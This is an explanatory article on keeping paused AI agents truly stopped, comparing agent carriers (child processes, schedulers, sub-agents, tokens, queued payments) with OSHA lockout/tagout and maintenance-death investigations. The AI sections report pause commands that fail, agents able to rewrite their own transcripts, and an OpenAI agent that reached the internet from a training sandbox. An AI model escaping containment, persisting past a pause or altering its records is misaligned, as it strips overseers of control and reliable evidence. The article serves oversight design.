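# Keeping paused AI agents paused during maintenance and intervention

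## What pausing an AI agent involves

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop, so that the model's output can operate tools and change things on other systems. Pausing an agent means stopping it from causing any new effects until an authorised person lifts the pause. An effect is any change outside the agent, such as a payment, a sent message or a deleted file. Companies run agents that write software, handle support requests and process finance work. The staff who look after these agents pause them for routine reasons, such as a fault or a new version of the model, as well as when something alarming happens.

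Pausing an agent is difficult mostly because an agent is more than one program. By the time an operator pauses it, the agent may have started other programs, queued work, scheduled jobs and handed tasks to agents on other companies' computers. Each of these can continue after the agent's own loop has halted.

Factories handle a similar problem with lockout/tagout, a procedure for keeping machines off during repairs. A worker disconnects the machine from its power source, then either locks the switch or valve in the off position (lockout) or attaches a tag warning others not to operate it (tagout). The repair begins only after the worker has tested that the machine cannot start.

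### The parts of a running agent

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent framework, which many engineers call a harness, turns that text into action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists the framework's functions: building each request to the model, running the tools the model calls, determining what needs a person's permission, storing the conversation and recovering from failures. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The framework sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the framework runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final answer. The process from a user's message to the final answer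 is called a turn, and it can include hundreds of tool calls.

An agent's model and tools often run in different places. The model may run on its provider's servers, while the tools run on the user's machine, in a container (a sealed-off software environment) or at whatever company offers the service. The same pause command can therefore arrive when the model is halfway through a sentence, which is harmless, or when a tool is in the middle of a bank transfer. Tools also differ in how their limits are enforced. Bolin notes that the sandbox in Codex CLI, which limits the files and networks a command can reach, covers only the built-in tool for running commands. Tools that the user adds from outside servers must enforce their own limits.

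An agent needs credentials to use somebody else's service. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt agents, describes these as the passwords and digital keys that give a program access to an account or service. An access token is a credential that usually has an expiry time, and in many systems anyone who has a copy can use it. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested three coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI) and found that under all three a process could read the environment settings, including secret keys, of another process belonging to the same user. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering account of the company's hosted agent service, describes moving tokens out of the container where model-written code runs and into a separate vault. Before the move, an attacker who obtained the tokens could have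 opened new, unrestricted sessions and assigned work to them.

*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) separates four kinds of agent memory: the working context the model sees at one step, durable notes kept across tasks, retrieved material, and the record of what the agent did. None of these acts by itself, but they shape what the agent does later. When Li and colleagues had an agent write a note to its memory file, the note appeared in the model's input at the next session under all three products, and deleting the file left a copy in the session transcript. A saved instruction to finish a batch of work can outlast a pause in the same way.

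Child processes, scheduled jobs and sub-agents run outside the loop. A child process is a program started by another program, and it can keep running after its parent has ended. A scheduled job is an entry in a timetable. If another service keeps that timetable, the job can start when no part of the agent is running. A sub-agent is a second agent that does part of the first agent's task, and it may run on the same machine or at another company. In all 45 runs, Li and colleagues found that a sub-agent could write outside its permitted folder exactly when its parent could, so delegating a task had not reduced the authority behind it. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent, so pausing the agent starts the task.

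In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) call anything that can preserve, transmit or exercise an agent's authority a carrier. Examples include child processes, delegated credentials, queue records, timers, retry records and reservations. The carriers that matter for a pause are those through which authority can remain after the agent's main process stops.

Carriers are easy to create because these parts are now standard. Li and colleagues surveyed five widely used agents, adding the open platforms OpenHands and AutoGPT to the three coding agents. All five had file access, the ability to start processes, sub-agents, stored memory and scheduling, at least in partial form. None has a documented way to suspend a live run. Their checkpoints rewind code and conversation, and resuming reloads saved text, so neither freezes work in progress. According to Anthropic's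 *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the company's hosted service, which the survey did not include, can pause and resume sessions because a log outside the framework holds every event. The log protects the session, but it does not control a payment that the session has already sent to a bank's queue.

### Four meanings of "stopped"

An operator who reports that an agent has stopped may mean that the model has stopped producing output, that the processes have ended, that the agent can no longer act, or that someone has proved it can no longer act. Most problems with pausing start when people confuse these meanings.

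When the framework cuts off the model's reply and sends no further requests, the model makes no new tool calls, but a call already under way may keep running. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C, the usual keyboard shortcut for halting a program, during a 30-second command in a framework Joshi had built. The framework immediately reported the command as aborted, but in all three trials the command kept running and completed its change to the system. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested frameworks' built-in pause commands and found that they can also let actions through. Sharma and Shah point out that agents may spend most of their time waiting for tools, remote services or people. An agent that looks idle may therefore have several calls outstanding.

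Ending the processes goes further, provided the operator ends the right ones. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Code's command for stopping a background task reported success and deleted the task from its list while the process kept running. Codex CLI stopped its task precisely. Even when a process does end, another may take over. Anthropic designed its hosted service so that when one framework process fails, a new one can read the session log and continue from the last event. In a design like that, an operator who only kills the process may just trigger a recovery. An empty process list also covers only one machine. According to Zhu and Wang, a process exit doesn't show whether the agent's authority has already passed into remote tasks, credentials, timers or queues.

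Isolation removes an agent's ability to act by cutting it off from what it needs, such as its credentials or its route to the network, whether or not anything is still running. *The Law of Stop* argues that instructions and training cannot reliably enforce a stop, which must rest on controls the agent cannot reach. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, has built an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The switch then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. According to Zhu and Wang, blocking one credential still leaves gaps, including credentials derived from it, permissions that some system has cached, and work that another system accepted before the block.

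Proving that a paused agent can no longer act requires a test, preferably one that does not rely on the mechanism that stopped it. Lu proposes an independent verifier that checks for running processes and pending tasks and confirms that access has been withdrawn, using criteria and records that neither the agent nor the shutdown software can change. Zhu and Wang set a stricter standard called quiescence, which means that withdrawn authority can produce no further effect. They accept a claim of quiescence only when every system on a declared list has accounted for the work it took on. Even then, the claim covers only the listed systems, and quiescence does not undo anything that happened earlier.

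A pause forbids new effects, so an agent is paused when it can no longer act. Its model may still be generating text, as long as that text can't operate any tool or account. An agent with a live scheduler entry is not paused, even if no process is running, because the scheduler can still start it. Stopping the model and ending its processes also matters, but mainly to the person who has to work on the agent.

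### Why people pause agents, and what they need

Repair often starts when a session gets stuck. In an early version of its hosted service, Anthropic kept the framework, the session and the working files in one container. A bug in the framework, a lost network packet and a failed container all looked the same from outside. To tell them apart, an engineer had to open a command line inside the container, but it often also held user data, so in practice the company could not debug the problem. An engineer in this situation needs the agent's state left in place, a safe way to inspect it, and assurance that nothing will start in the meantime.

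A pause that ends on a timer fails that last requirement. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause as a suspension that lasts until a set condition resolves, with an optional timeout after which the agent resumes. This works for the paper's example, a tool call that waits while software rechecks a permission, but a timeout could also restart the agent while an engineer is halfway through editing its settings.

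Updates are less disruptive, because operators can choose when to make them and can often let current work finish first. Anthropic treats an agent as a group of settings that specify its model, prompt, tools and limits. It treats a move to a new model as a change to those settings, followed by new tests. During an update, the pause needs to separate the old version's work from the new version's. Otherwise, a sub-agent that the old version briefed, or a job that it scheduled, can finish after the change while following instructions that nobody maintains anymore.

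An investigator needs evidence of what the agent observed, which action it proposed, the result of the permission check, which tool ran, and what the tool returned. Sharma and Shah list these as things operators must be able to reconstruct. Killing an agent's processes destroys anything they held only in working memory, so an investigator would rather freeze the agent than end it, but none of the five surveyed agents has a documented way to freeze a live run. The written record also needs protection, because Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts when running in a mode that skips permission checks.

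When intervening to stop an agent that is currently doing harm, speed matters most. Lu accepts that checking should then come after the stop rather than delay it. Stopping can still be slow. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes a run that had reached the internet from a training sandbox. Axios reported that OpenAI has since overhauled its procedure and that responders must now pause suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

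Thirty minutes is a long time for some agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in early 2026 only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted more than 42 minutes, and the typical turn was much shorter. If those figures are any guide, a responder who takes the full half hour will often arrive after the turn has ended, when only its carriers are left to stop. Other agents stay active for days or weeks, so the same half hour may fall in the middle of their work.

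These needs can conflict. The quickest way to halt a harmful agent is to kill everything it runs, but that leaves investigators with less to examine.

### An invented example: the invoice agent

A hypothetical agent pays a company's supplier invoices overnight. It has started a child process that converts invoice files into a format it can read, and it has handed part of its work to a sub-agent hosted by another provider. A scheduler is set to run a payment job at 02:00. The agent receives an access token at 01:30 that lasts 60 minutes, and it queues one payment at 01:39. An operator pauses the agent at 01:40.

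| Part | State at 01:40 | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Model and loop | Possibly in the middle of a reply or a tool call | A tool call that the framework has already started runs to its end |
| Child process | Converting files | It goes on reading, writing and replacing files |
| Sub-agent | Running on another provider's computers | It continues its task with whatever access it has |
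| Queued payment | Waiting since 01:39 | The payment system takes it from the queue and pays |
| Access token | Valid until 02:30 | Anything that holds a copy can use it for another 50 minutes |
| Payment job | Due at 02:00 | The scheduler starts it 20 minutes into the pause |

At 01:41 the operator's screen may well show a stopped agent. The token doesn't expire until 02:30, so if the operator relies on its expiry, it will still be valid when the 02:00 job is due. If the payment system checked the token when it accepted the queued payment at 01:39, it may pay without checking again, even if the token is no longer valid. Similarly, in Zhu and Wang's main counterexample, a controller receives confirmation that a task is cancelled, revokes the token and sees the local process exit, but a remote worker can still act on a message that the queue had accepted earlier.

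It is harder to tell whether the sub-agent has stopped, because the operator cannot see the other provider's machines. The work may finish even after that provider acknowledges a request to cancel it. Zhu and Wang note that A2A, a protocol agents use to pass tasks to one another, guarantees only an attempt at cancellation.

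## How lockout and tagout isolate a machine

A machine that has stopped moving can still injure the person repairing it, because its power may still be connected or energy may remain inside it. In the United States, a federal rule, 29 CFR 1910.147, requires employers to deal with both dangers. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety, issued the rule in 1989. *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, as the rule is titled, applies to servicing and maintenance wherever a machine could hurt someone by starting unexpectedly or releasing stored energy. It defines a machine as energised if it is connected to an energy source or contains residual or stored energy, so a disconnected machine can still count as energised.

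The rule covers most of general industry but not construction, farming, maritime work, oil and gas drilling, or power installations that electric utilities control. It distinguishes authorised employees, who lock or tag the machine and do the repair, from affected employees, who operate the machine or work near it. Someone must notify the affected employees before the locks go on and after they come off.

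### The required sequence

OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), the notice that introduced the rule, describes the death of a worker who was partly inside an asphalt mixer, changing its paddles. A colleague dusting the control room accidentally hit a toggle switch, and the mixer's door closed on the worker's head and killed him. Nobody had cut the power to the electrical switches or shut off the compressed air that moved the door.

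The standard sets out six steps, which workers must take in order. On the mixer, they would have gone roughly like this:

1. Know the energy sources. Before anyone turns the machine off, the authorised employee must know what types of energy it uses, how much, what the hazards are and how to control them. The mixer had at least two sources, electricity and compressed air.
2. Shut the machine down in an orderly way, because a badly handled stop can create new hazards.
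3. Isolate it. The worker finds and operates every device needed to cut the machine off from its energy sources, here an electrical disconnect switch and an air valve.
4. Put a lock or tag on each of those devices. A lock must hold the device in the safe or off position.
5. Make stored energy safe. Air trapped between the closed valve and the door might still move the door, so the worker would release the air or block the door in place.
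6. Verify the isolation before starting work, for instance by trying the start button.

Workers release stored energy after applying the locks because a supply that is still connected could replace whatever they release. Energy can also build up again in a locked-out machine. If it could return to a dangerous level, OSHA requires workers to keep verifying the machine's isolation until the job is finished or that buildup is no longer possible.

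Another death in the 1989 notice shows why isolation alone is not enough. Two workers were repairing a press brake, a machine that bends sheet metal, and the power had been off for ten minutes. They fitted a metal bar into a notch on the flywheel casing to turn the flywheel by hand, but it had not completely stopped. The bar flew across the workplace and killed a colleague who was watching from a ladder. The invoice agent's queued payment resembles that flywheel because it was already on its way when the operator paused the agent.

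Employers must put the procedure for their machines in writing, including how to test that the controls worked. In a third case, workers had shut down a waste paper shredder but not the conveyor that fed it. A man who climbed onto the machine fell onto the conveyor, which carried him into the shredder's opening. The site had no energy control procedure. A written one could have listed the conveyor as something to shut off.

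OSHA excuses employers from writing a procedure only for very simple machines. The machine must have a single, easily identified energy source and no stored energy that could endanger anyone. One lock, controlled only by the person doing the work, must be enough to disable it. The work must not endanger other employees, and the employer must have had no earlier accidents from unexpected start-up during servicing.

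### Why a stop button does not isolate a machine

Under the standard, an energy isolating device is a mechanical device that physically prevents energy from being transmitted or released. Circuit breakers, disconnect switches, line valves and blocks qualify, but push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices do not.

A control circuit is the wiring, and on newer machines the software, that determines when the machine runs. Pressing the stop button signals this circuit to stop the motor, but the energy supply stays connected. A person pressing the wrong button or a fault in the circuit could therefore start the machine again. Opening a disconnect switch cuts off the supply, so a start signal cannot start the motor. A hand-operated switch of any shape counts as an isolating device if it disconnects a circuit from all its live supply wires at once.

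When OSHA excluded control circuits, it was concerned about component failure, program errors, magnetic interference, electrical surges, and improper use or maintenance, according to its request for information (Federal Register, 2019). Human error was at least as prominent in the 1989 notice. In four of its seven fatal cases, someone operated a control while a worker was in the machine's path. In one of those four, the victim himself accidentally activated the starting switch when he leaned over a vacuum forming machine.

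*Power buttons not energy isolating devices*, a guide from the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, points out that emergency stops do not isolate a machine. They can stop a machine quickly, but a worker who then reaches inside is relying on the control circuit to keep it stopped.

An agent framework's pause command works like a stop button. It signals the software running the agent to stop but leaves the agent's credentials and network connections in place. Joshi's Ctrl-C was the same kind of control. It left a command running and did not isolate anything.

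### Locks and tags

After a worker opens a disconnect switch, a lock physically keeps it open. OSHA requires locks strong enough that removing one without the key or combination takes excessive force or unusual techniques, such as bolt cutters. A tag's fastener must hold against at least 50 pounds of force and be about as good as a nylon cable tie, so that the tag does not come off by accident. But anyone who ignores the tag can still turn the power back on.

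Employers who use tags must train workers in the limitations of tags. The standard lists several: a tag does not physically restrain the switch, it works only if everyone in the area can read and understand it, and it "may evoke a false sense of security". That false sense of security is a particular danger for the person doing the repair, because a tagged machine looks isolated but the worker's safety depends on everyone else leaving the switch alone.

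Tags are mainly for energy-isolating devices that cannot take a lock. If a device can take one, the employer must use a lock unless it can show that tags would protect workers equally well. To show this, the employer must attach the tag where the lock would have gone, comply with all the rules on tags and consider additional safety measures. OSHA's examples are removing part of the isolating circuit, blocking a controlling switch, opening a second disconnect and taking the handle off a valve. All four make the machine physically harder to start, so in practice a tag protects workers as well as a lock only when combined with another barrier.

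The standard is also meant to reduce the number of machines that cannot be locked out. Since 2 January 1990, employers who install new machines, or who replace or substantially modify old ones, have had to ensure that the isolating devices can accept locks.

### Personal locks, group work and inspections

Each lock must show who applied it, and employers may not use these locks for any other purpose. Only the authorised employees doing the work may apply them. Normally the person who applied a lock also removes it, so a worker inside a machine does not have to rely on a colleague to remember that they are there.

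The standard does not apply to plug-in equipment if unplugging it removes the danger of an unexpected start and the person doing the work has exclusive control of the plug. A plug on the far side of the room, where someone else could put it back in the socket, would not meet the second condition.

An instruction to keep away from a switch does not replace a worker's own lock. J. J. Keller reproduces an OSHA letter about a related rule for power plants. The rule lets a system operator place and remove locks for workers who cannot physically reach the devices. According to the letter, an employer cannot create a similar exception by forbidding workers to approach devices they could otherwise reach.

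Crews need the same protection as individuals, and *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2020), a copy of the standard in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), sets out the rules for groups. Each authorised employee attaches a personal lock or tag to a shared device, often a lockbox, when starting work and removes it when stopping. The box typically holds the keys to the locks on the machine, and nobody can reach them until the last worker has removed their own lock. This prevents a supervisor who has lost track of somebody from restarting the machine. One authorised employee has primary responsibility for the group and must be able to find out who is still exposed. If several crews work on the same machine, one authorised employee coordinates them.

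Employers must inspect each energy control procedure at least once a year. The inspector must be an authorised employee who does not use the procedure, since someone who uses it every day might not notice a step they have stopped taking. The inspector reviews each authorised employee's responsibilities with them. Where the procedure relies on tags, the inspector must also do this with affected employees, whose cooperation keeps a tagged machine off. The employer then certifies the inspection, recording the machine, the date, the employees included and the inspector's name. If the inspection finds that workers have misunderstood or departed from the procedure, the employer must retrain them.

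### Why OSHA issued the rule in 1989

OSHA already had lockout requirements for particular equipment, including cranes, mechanical power presses and sawmills, but some required that a machine be lockable without requiring anyone to lock it. For other machines, OSHA mostly relied on employers' general legal duty to protect workers from serious hazards. If an employer contested a citation, OSHA had to prove that the hazard was recognised and could cause death or serious physical harm.

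In 1979 the United Auto Workers petitioned OSHA for an emergency standard. The union submitted summaries of cases in which 22 of its members had died since 1974, and attributed all the deaths to lockout-related causes. It argued that electricity was no longer the only concern, because modern equipment also held energy in hydraulic and compressed-air systems, springs, capacitors and suspended parts. OSHA declined and began the ordinary rulemaking process, which took another ten years. Many commenters agreed about the hazard but disagreed about whether locks were necessary or tags were enough. The final rule favours locks but allows employers to use tags if they can justify them.

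OSHA believed that failure to control energy accounted for nearly 10 percent of serious accidents in many industries. It expected the rule to prevent about 122 deaths a year, along with 28,400 injuries that led to lost workdays and 31,900 that did not. OSHA published these forecasts before the rule took effect, so they do not measure how many injuries it has prevented. ISHN's *OSHA control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout) standard*, a trade magazine's summary, gives the effective date as 2 January 1990.

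### The exception for minor servicing

OSHA's lockout/tagout standard does not cover normal production, where separate rules on machine guards apply. It covers servicing during production only if a worker has to remove or bypass a safety device, or put part of their body into a dangerous area of the machine. Even then, it exempts minor tool changes, adjustments and similar tasks that are routine, repetitive and integral to production, as long as the employer protects workers effectively in some other way.

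The 1989 notice illustrates the boundary with a table saw. A worker who adjusts a piece of wood with the guard in place is doing production work, so the lockout rule does not apply. If a piece jams against the blade and the worker removes the guard to reach it, the worker is servicing the saw, and the rule applies if this exposes them to an unexpected start or to stored energy. A worker who frees the wood with a special tool, keeping their hands clear of the blade, does not need to lock out the saw. Even a ten-second job can require a lock, because the rule depends mainly on whether the machine could hurt the worker.

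Some larger jobs also need power. A consultant asked OSHA about a client that had to move machines in small steps while setting them up for a new product, which is impossible with the main supply locked off. OSHA (2024) replied that if the minor-servicing exception does not apply, the employer may restore power only for as long as testing or positioning requires it, must protect workers throughout, and must isolate the machine again before any further servicing.

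### The dispute over control circuits

Many employers and safety specialists want OSHA to let them rely on modern control circuits for more of this work. Safety-rated circuits can duplicate important components, check themselves for faults and put the machine into a safe state when something fails. The Federal Register notice lists other claimed benefits, including less downtime and workers being more willing to use the devices. Some machines need power to stay in a safe condition, and operating an isolating device repeatedly can increase the risk.

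3E's *LOTO 4.0*, a trade report from 2026, describes a congressional hearing in May at which Melissa Peters, an employment lawyer, called the lockout standard "frozen in 1989 technology". Peters argued that slow lockout procedures tempt workers to take shortcuts when they only need to clear a jam. That is a good reason to allow quicker protection for short jobs at the edge of a machine, but a weaker reason to trust a control circuit when somebody has climbed inside. OSHA made a similar distinction in 2019, when it suggested that employers typically use control-circuit devices for tasks such as machine setup, which don't require extensive disassembly or entry into areas that are hard to leave quickly.

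OSHA has granted individual companies permanent variances from the rule. In 2016 it let Nucor Steel Connecticut use a control-circuit system for one task, grinding the rolls on a steel mill stand. Only the employee holding a special key could restart the machine, and the company kept that key under group lockout procedures. OSHA approved the system because workers kept personal control over restarting, could test the isolation by trying to start the machine, and could be identified before a restart. It also found that internal faults, such as relay contacts welded together, would not cause a critical failure without alerting workers. The agency judged the complete system, including its procedures, rather than the reliability of its parts.

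OSHA's *Letters of Interpretation*, an index of documents on the standard, lists the Nucor variance as revoked in 2023 but gives no reason, so the revocation alone is not evidence that the system failed. Another variance exempted the car-parts maker Gestamp from the isolation step itself, and OSHA's *Gestamp West Virginia LLC* (2021) confirmed that it was still in effect that November.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) publishes a voluntary industry standard, Z244.1, whose 1982 edition was the main basis for OSHA's rule. The 2016 edition kept lockout as the primary method but accepted alternatives if the employer had documented the risks and could show that the alternatives gave effective protection. Safety+Health's *Alternative measures for lockout/tagout* notes that this guidance extended beyond the routine, repetitive tasks that OSHA exempts. According to 3E, the 2024 edition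 gave alternative methods equal status with lockout and added cybersecurity considerations.

Following Z244.1 does not guarantee compliance with federal law. In its 2024 letter, OSHA declined to recognise the ANSI definition of alternative methods and explained that employers can comply by following a voluntary standard only if OSHA has adopted it into its own rules. In a 1996 case involving General Motors, a federal appeals court held that employers did not need lockout procedures if they could show that automated systems had made an unexpected start impossible. Lawrence Halprin, a lawyer who has worked on OSHA's lockout standard for decades, told 3E that the agency has struggled since that ruling to enforce the standard consistently at highly automated plants.

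Some people who want the rule updated still don't trust computers to do the job of a lock. Adele Abrams, a lawyer and safety professional, recalled a case where a contractor and its host company misunderstood each other about a shutdown procedure. A crew powered down a computer system, and equipment that workers believed they had isolated came back on while an electrician was working on it. The electrician nearly died. This is one lawyer's recollection, but it shows a weakness that better components would not fix, because the electrician's safety depended on other people understanding what the computer would do. A personal lock on the power supply should have kept the equipment off despite the misunderstanding.

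OSHA is reconsidering its position. Safety+Health's *Trump administration issues latest regulatory agenda* reported in July 2026 that the agency planned to publish a proposed rule by November, probably covering computer-based controls. In the agenda entry, reproduced in SAFTENG's *OSHA Plans to submit another NPRM for LOTO in November*, OSHA classifies the change as deregulatory, argues that the existing rule impedes innovation, and lists the expected costs, benefits and risks as still under development. OSHA had apparently not published the proposal by early December 2026, and the 1989 definition, which excludes push buttons and other control circuits, remains in force.

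## What investigations of maintenance deaths found

The dispute over control circuits depends partly on how isolation fails in practice, and the most detailed accounts of such failures come from investigations of deaths. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US research agency, runs the Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation (FACE) programme. Its investigators interview employers and workers, examine the site and the equipment, and read police and medical reports. They do not assign blame. Each report ends with recommendations for preventing similar deaths.

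### Which steps people missed

NIOSH's *Preventing Worker Deaths from Uncontrolled Release of Electrical, Mechanical, and Other Types* (1999) reviews the programme's investigations from 1982 to 1997. Of 1,281 fatal incidents, 152 involved installing, maintaining, servicing or repairing equipment. NIOSH sorted these by what had gone wrong:

| What went wrong | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody fully cut off, blocked or released the energy | 124 | 82% |
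| Someone cut off the energy, but nobody locked and tagged the controls | 17 | 11% |
| Nobody checked that the energy was off before work began | 11 | 7% |

The three figures add up to 152, so NIOSH evidently counted each incident once. A worker who never shut off the power probably didn't test for it either, but that death would appear only in the top row. The number of deaths in which nobody tested is therefore probably much higher than 11.

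NIOSH's 2011 bulletin, *Using Lockout and Tagout Procedures to Prevent Injury and Death*, extends the count to 2006, for a total of 185 deaths. Failure to cut off or release the energy completely contributed to 142 of them, and failure to lock and tag afterwards contributed to 31. The bulletin gives no figure for missing tests. Subtracting the earlier totals leaves 33 newer deaths, and 14 of those involved a failure to lock and tag. That is a much larger share than before 1998, if NIOSH classified the deaths the same way both times, but the numbers are small.

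NIOSH's *Conducting a Periodic Inspection for Each Procedure in a Hazardous Energy Control* reports more than 160 lockout-related cases in an OSHA database for 2018 to 2020. This figure combines injuries with deaths and comes from a different source, so we can't use it to tell whether deaths have risen or fallen.

### An air line nobody locked

In January 2006 a millwright at a South Carolina lumber mill stayed after his shift to repair a debarker, a machine that strips bark from logs. He was welding new metal onto the worn teeth of its feed rolls. The debarker had six electrical supplies and a compressed-air supply that moved the rolls up and down. According to NIOSH's *Millwright Killed When Pinned Between the Feed Rolls of a Debarker* (2007), he put his own locks on two of the electrical supplies but left the other four and the air line connected, and he did not release the air pressure.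 About ten minutes into the job, he apparently put his head between the rolls to reach more of the teeth. The air system cycled automatically and the rolls closed on him.

The millwright had some general lockout training but had never done this repair, and the mill's written procedure would not have helped him much. It called for switching off the breakers but not for locking them. It listed the air valve as at the bottom right of the debarker. To reach the valve from the front, a worker had to climb to a catwalk, walk 20 feet and go down steep steps to the back of the machine. The procedure also left out how to release the air and check that the pressure was gone.

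NIOSH recommended a checklist for each machine, with a drawing of every disconnect. It also suggested redesigning the debarker so that it would need only one electrical lock and one air lock. An operator pausing an AI agent can also miss a carrier if nobody has listed them all.

### A roll held up by air

Another millwright died inside a debarker at an Oregon sawmill in February 2004. *Sawmill worker crushed during debarker maintenance*, a report from the programme's Oregon branch, OR-FACE, describes how he switched off the electricity at a panel within five feet of the machine, then knelt under a 6,000-pound roll held up by compressed air. Two pins for securing the roll hung from the machine's frame, but he did not insert them.

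Elsewhere in the mill, a coworker who had been there for six weeks shut off the compressor and released the air so he could replace a part on the compressed-air system. The roll came down and crushed the millwright. Neither man knew what the other was doing, and the coworker apparently did not know that the air was holding anything up.

Nobody had restarted a machine. The coworker had shut off the air to one system, which was a sensible way to start that repair, but the same air supply was holding the roll in place on a different machine. The pins would have held the roll even without air.

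Some equipment stores energy without being connected to a supply that workers could disconnect. In another case from the NIOSH review, the owner of a repair business was taking a wheel off a heavy road-testing cart without first letting the air out of the tyre. He did not realise that some of the 20 wheel nuts held the two halves of the rim together. When he removed the nineteenth nut, the tyre exploded and the rim killed him.

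### A mixer switched back on

At a concrete-pipe plant in Tennessee, a labourer and a machine operator cleaned out the mixer at the end of each shift. The usual procedure was to switch off the breaker, about 35 feet away, then press the mixer's toggle switch to make sure that it would not start, and only then climb in. NIOSH's *Laborer Fatally Injured While Cleaning Concrete Mixer* reconstructs what happened on 15 May 1995:

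1. The operator switched off the breaker but went to make a telephone call before testing the mixer.
2. The labourer, who didn't know that the breaker was already off, went to switch it off and turned it on instead.
3. He climbed into the mixer without pressing the toggle switch.
4. The operator came back and pressed the switch to check that the power was off, which started the mixer.

The labourer died about four hours later. Nobody saw the whole sequence, so investigators had to infer part of it.

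A lock on the breaker would have stopped the labourer from turning it on and shown him that the operator had already been there, but the old breaker box could not be fitted with one. The company had once had a lockout procedure, but nobody knew when or why it had lapsed.

The operator was right to test the switch, but did so after the labourer had climbed into the mixer, and the test killed him. If the labourer had pressed the switch before climbing in, the empty mixer would have started and he would have known that the power was on. Trying to start something is a safe test only when everyone is clear, and the person about to go in needs to do the test or see it done.

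Workers still die in mixers. In September 2025 a 29-year-old certified operator died inside an industrial concrete mixer in Trussville, Alabama, where he was believed to be removing concrete with an air-powered chisel. Insurance Journal's *Authorities Examining Why Concrete Mixer Turned On, Killing Alabama Worker* (2025) reported that the investigation was continuing.

### Piper Alpha

The explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988 also began with equipment that was out of service for maintenance. The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid it separated from natural gas. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*, workers had isolated pump A for a job on its motor coupling. Under a separate permit, they had also removed the pump's pressure relief valve. They had almost certainly covered the opening with a blind flange, a metal disc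 that closes off a pipe, but nobody tested the disc for leaks.

At about 21:45 pump B cut out, and the operators could not restart it. They would have known that pump A was out of service. But the Loss Prevention Bulletin (2018) notes that maintenance on pump A had not started, which probably made it look available. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, believed that the night staff tried to start pump A without knowing that the valve was missing, according to Hansard (1990), the record of British parliamentary debates. The inquiry concluded that the first explosion most likely came from condensate leaking past the disc. As little as 30 kilograms may have escaped, over about thirty seconds.

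The disaster killed 167 people. SPE's *Process Safety* attributes its scale mainly to the large amount of fuel in the three high-pressure pipelines connected to the platform. A better lockout could have prevented the first leak, but it would not have made those pipelines less dangerous.

The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned* recounts that Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha found failings in the shift handover and the permit system. The pump was off for two reasons, and the night shift knew only one. A separate lock for the valve job could have kept the pump off until someone refitted the valve. Two teams can also pause one AI agent for different reasons, and the first to finish should not be able to restart it.

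### What a final test would have caught

A final test is most useful when people have isolated the wrong thing, or only part of the right one, and believe they have finished. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Injuries Related to Servicing Equipment* (1981) surveyed 833 workers in 25 states who had been hurt while servicing equipment in late 1980. Only two had tried to lock out the equipment fully. One locked out the wrong power line, and the other missed a second line that joined the wiring beyond the lock. Apparently nobody tested either lockout, and a test for power would have exposed both mistakes.

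Similar mistakes have killed electrical workers. At a New Jersey substation in 1991, a mechanic asked whether a line was disconnected and grounded, and a colleague told him it was. A back-up line was still feeding current into some of the same equipment. The mechanic climbed a ladder to free a jammed switch, touched a live conductor, fell 12 feet and died the next day. The crew had a test stick that lights up near high voltage, but nobody used it. *Power Substation Worker Falls 12 Feet to His Death* (NJDOH FACE, 1991) concluded that a test would have prevented the death.

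OSHA's *Accident Report Detail* describes a 1989 death with the same pattern. A worker was tightening a part in a circuit breaker that had a warning tag but was still powered from another source, and again nobody had tested it.

Pressing the start button is not always enough to show that a machine is safe, because each source of energy needs a test that can detect it. At the Oregon sawmill, the button would have done nothing because the electricity was off, and the millwright might have taken that as proof that the machine was safe. Looking for the pins would have been a useful check. In South Carolina, a pressure reading on the air line would have shown that it was still under pressure, whether or not the start button moved the rolls.

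A test also shows only the condition of the equipment at the time of the test. In a West Virginia case from the NIOSH review, three contract workers were cleaning high-voltage equipment at a power plant. The breaker was off and tagged but not locked, which the plant's rules allowed. Plant staff restored the power without telling the workers, and one of them touched two live terminals. If the power came back after the cleaning began, a test at the start would have found nothing wrong. A lock would have protected the workers for the whole job.

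The Bureau of Labor Statistics survey suggests roughly how much a test could add. Among the injured workers who had turned their machines off, about half were hurt because someone or something switched the equipment back on by accident. Most often it was a coworker who did not know about the repair, so these workers needed a lock. Leftover energy injured more than a fifth, usually because parts were still coasting or because the machine moved when a jam cleared. Pressing the start button would not have revealed either danger. Faulty switches and valves caused most of the remaining injuries, and a test before work should catch many of these faults.

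But nearly eight in ten of the injured workers had not turned the machine off. Most often they thought it unnecessary or believed they could not do the job without power, although in many cases the job would only have been harder. Some wiped moving rollers because that was the quickest way to clean them. One in five mentioned pressure to keep production on schedule. A test would not have helped those who already knew the machine was running. It could have warned the one in ten who had not realised that the power was on, but people who skip isolation may well skip the test too.

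### What the death reports leave out

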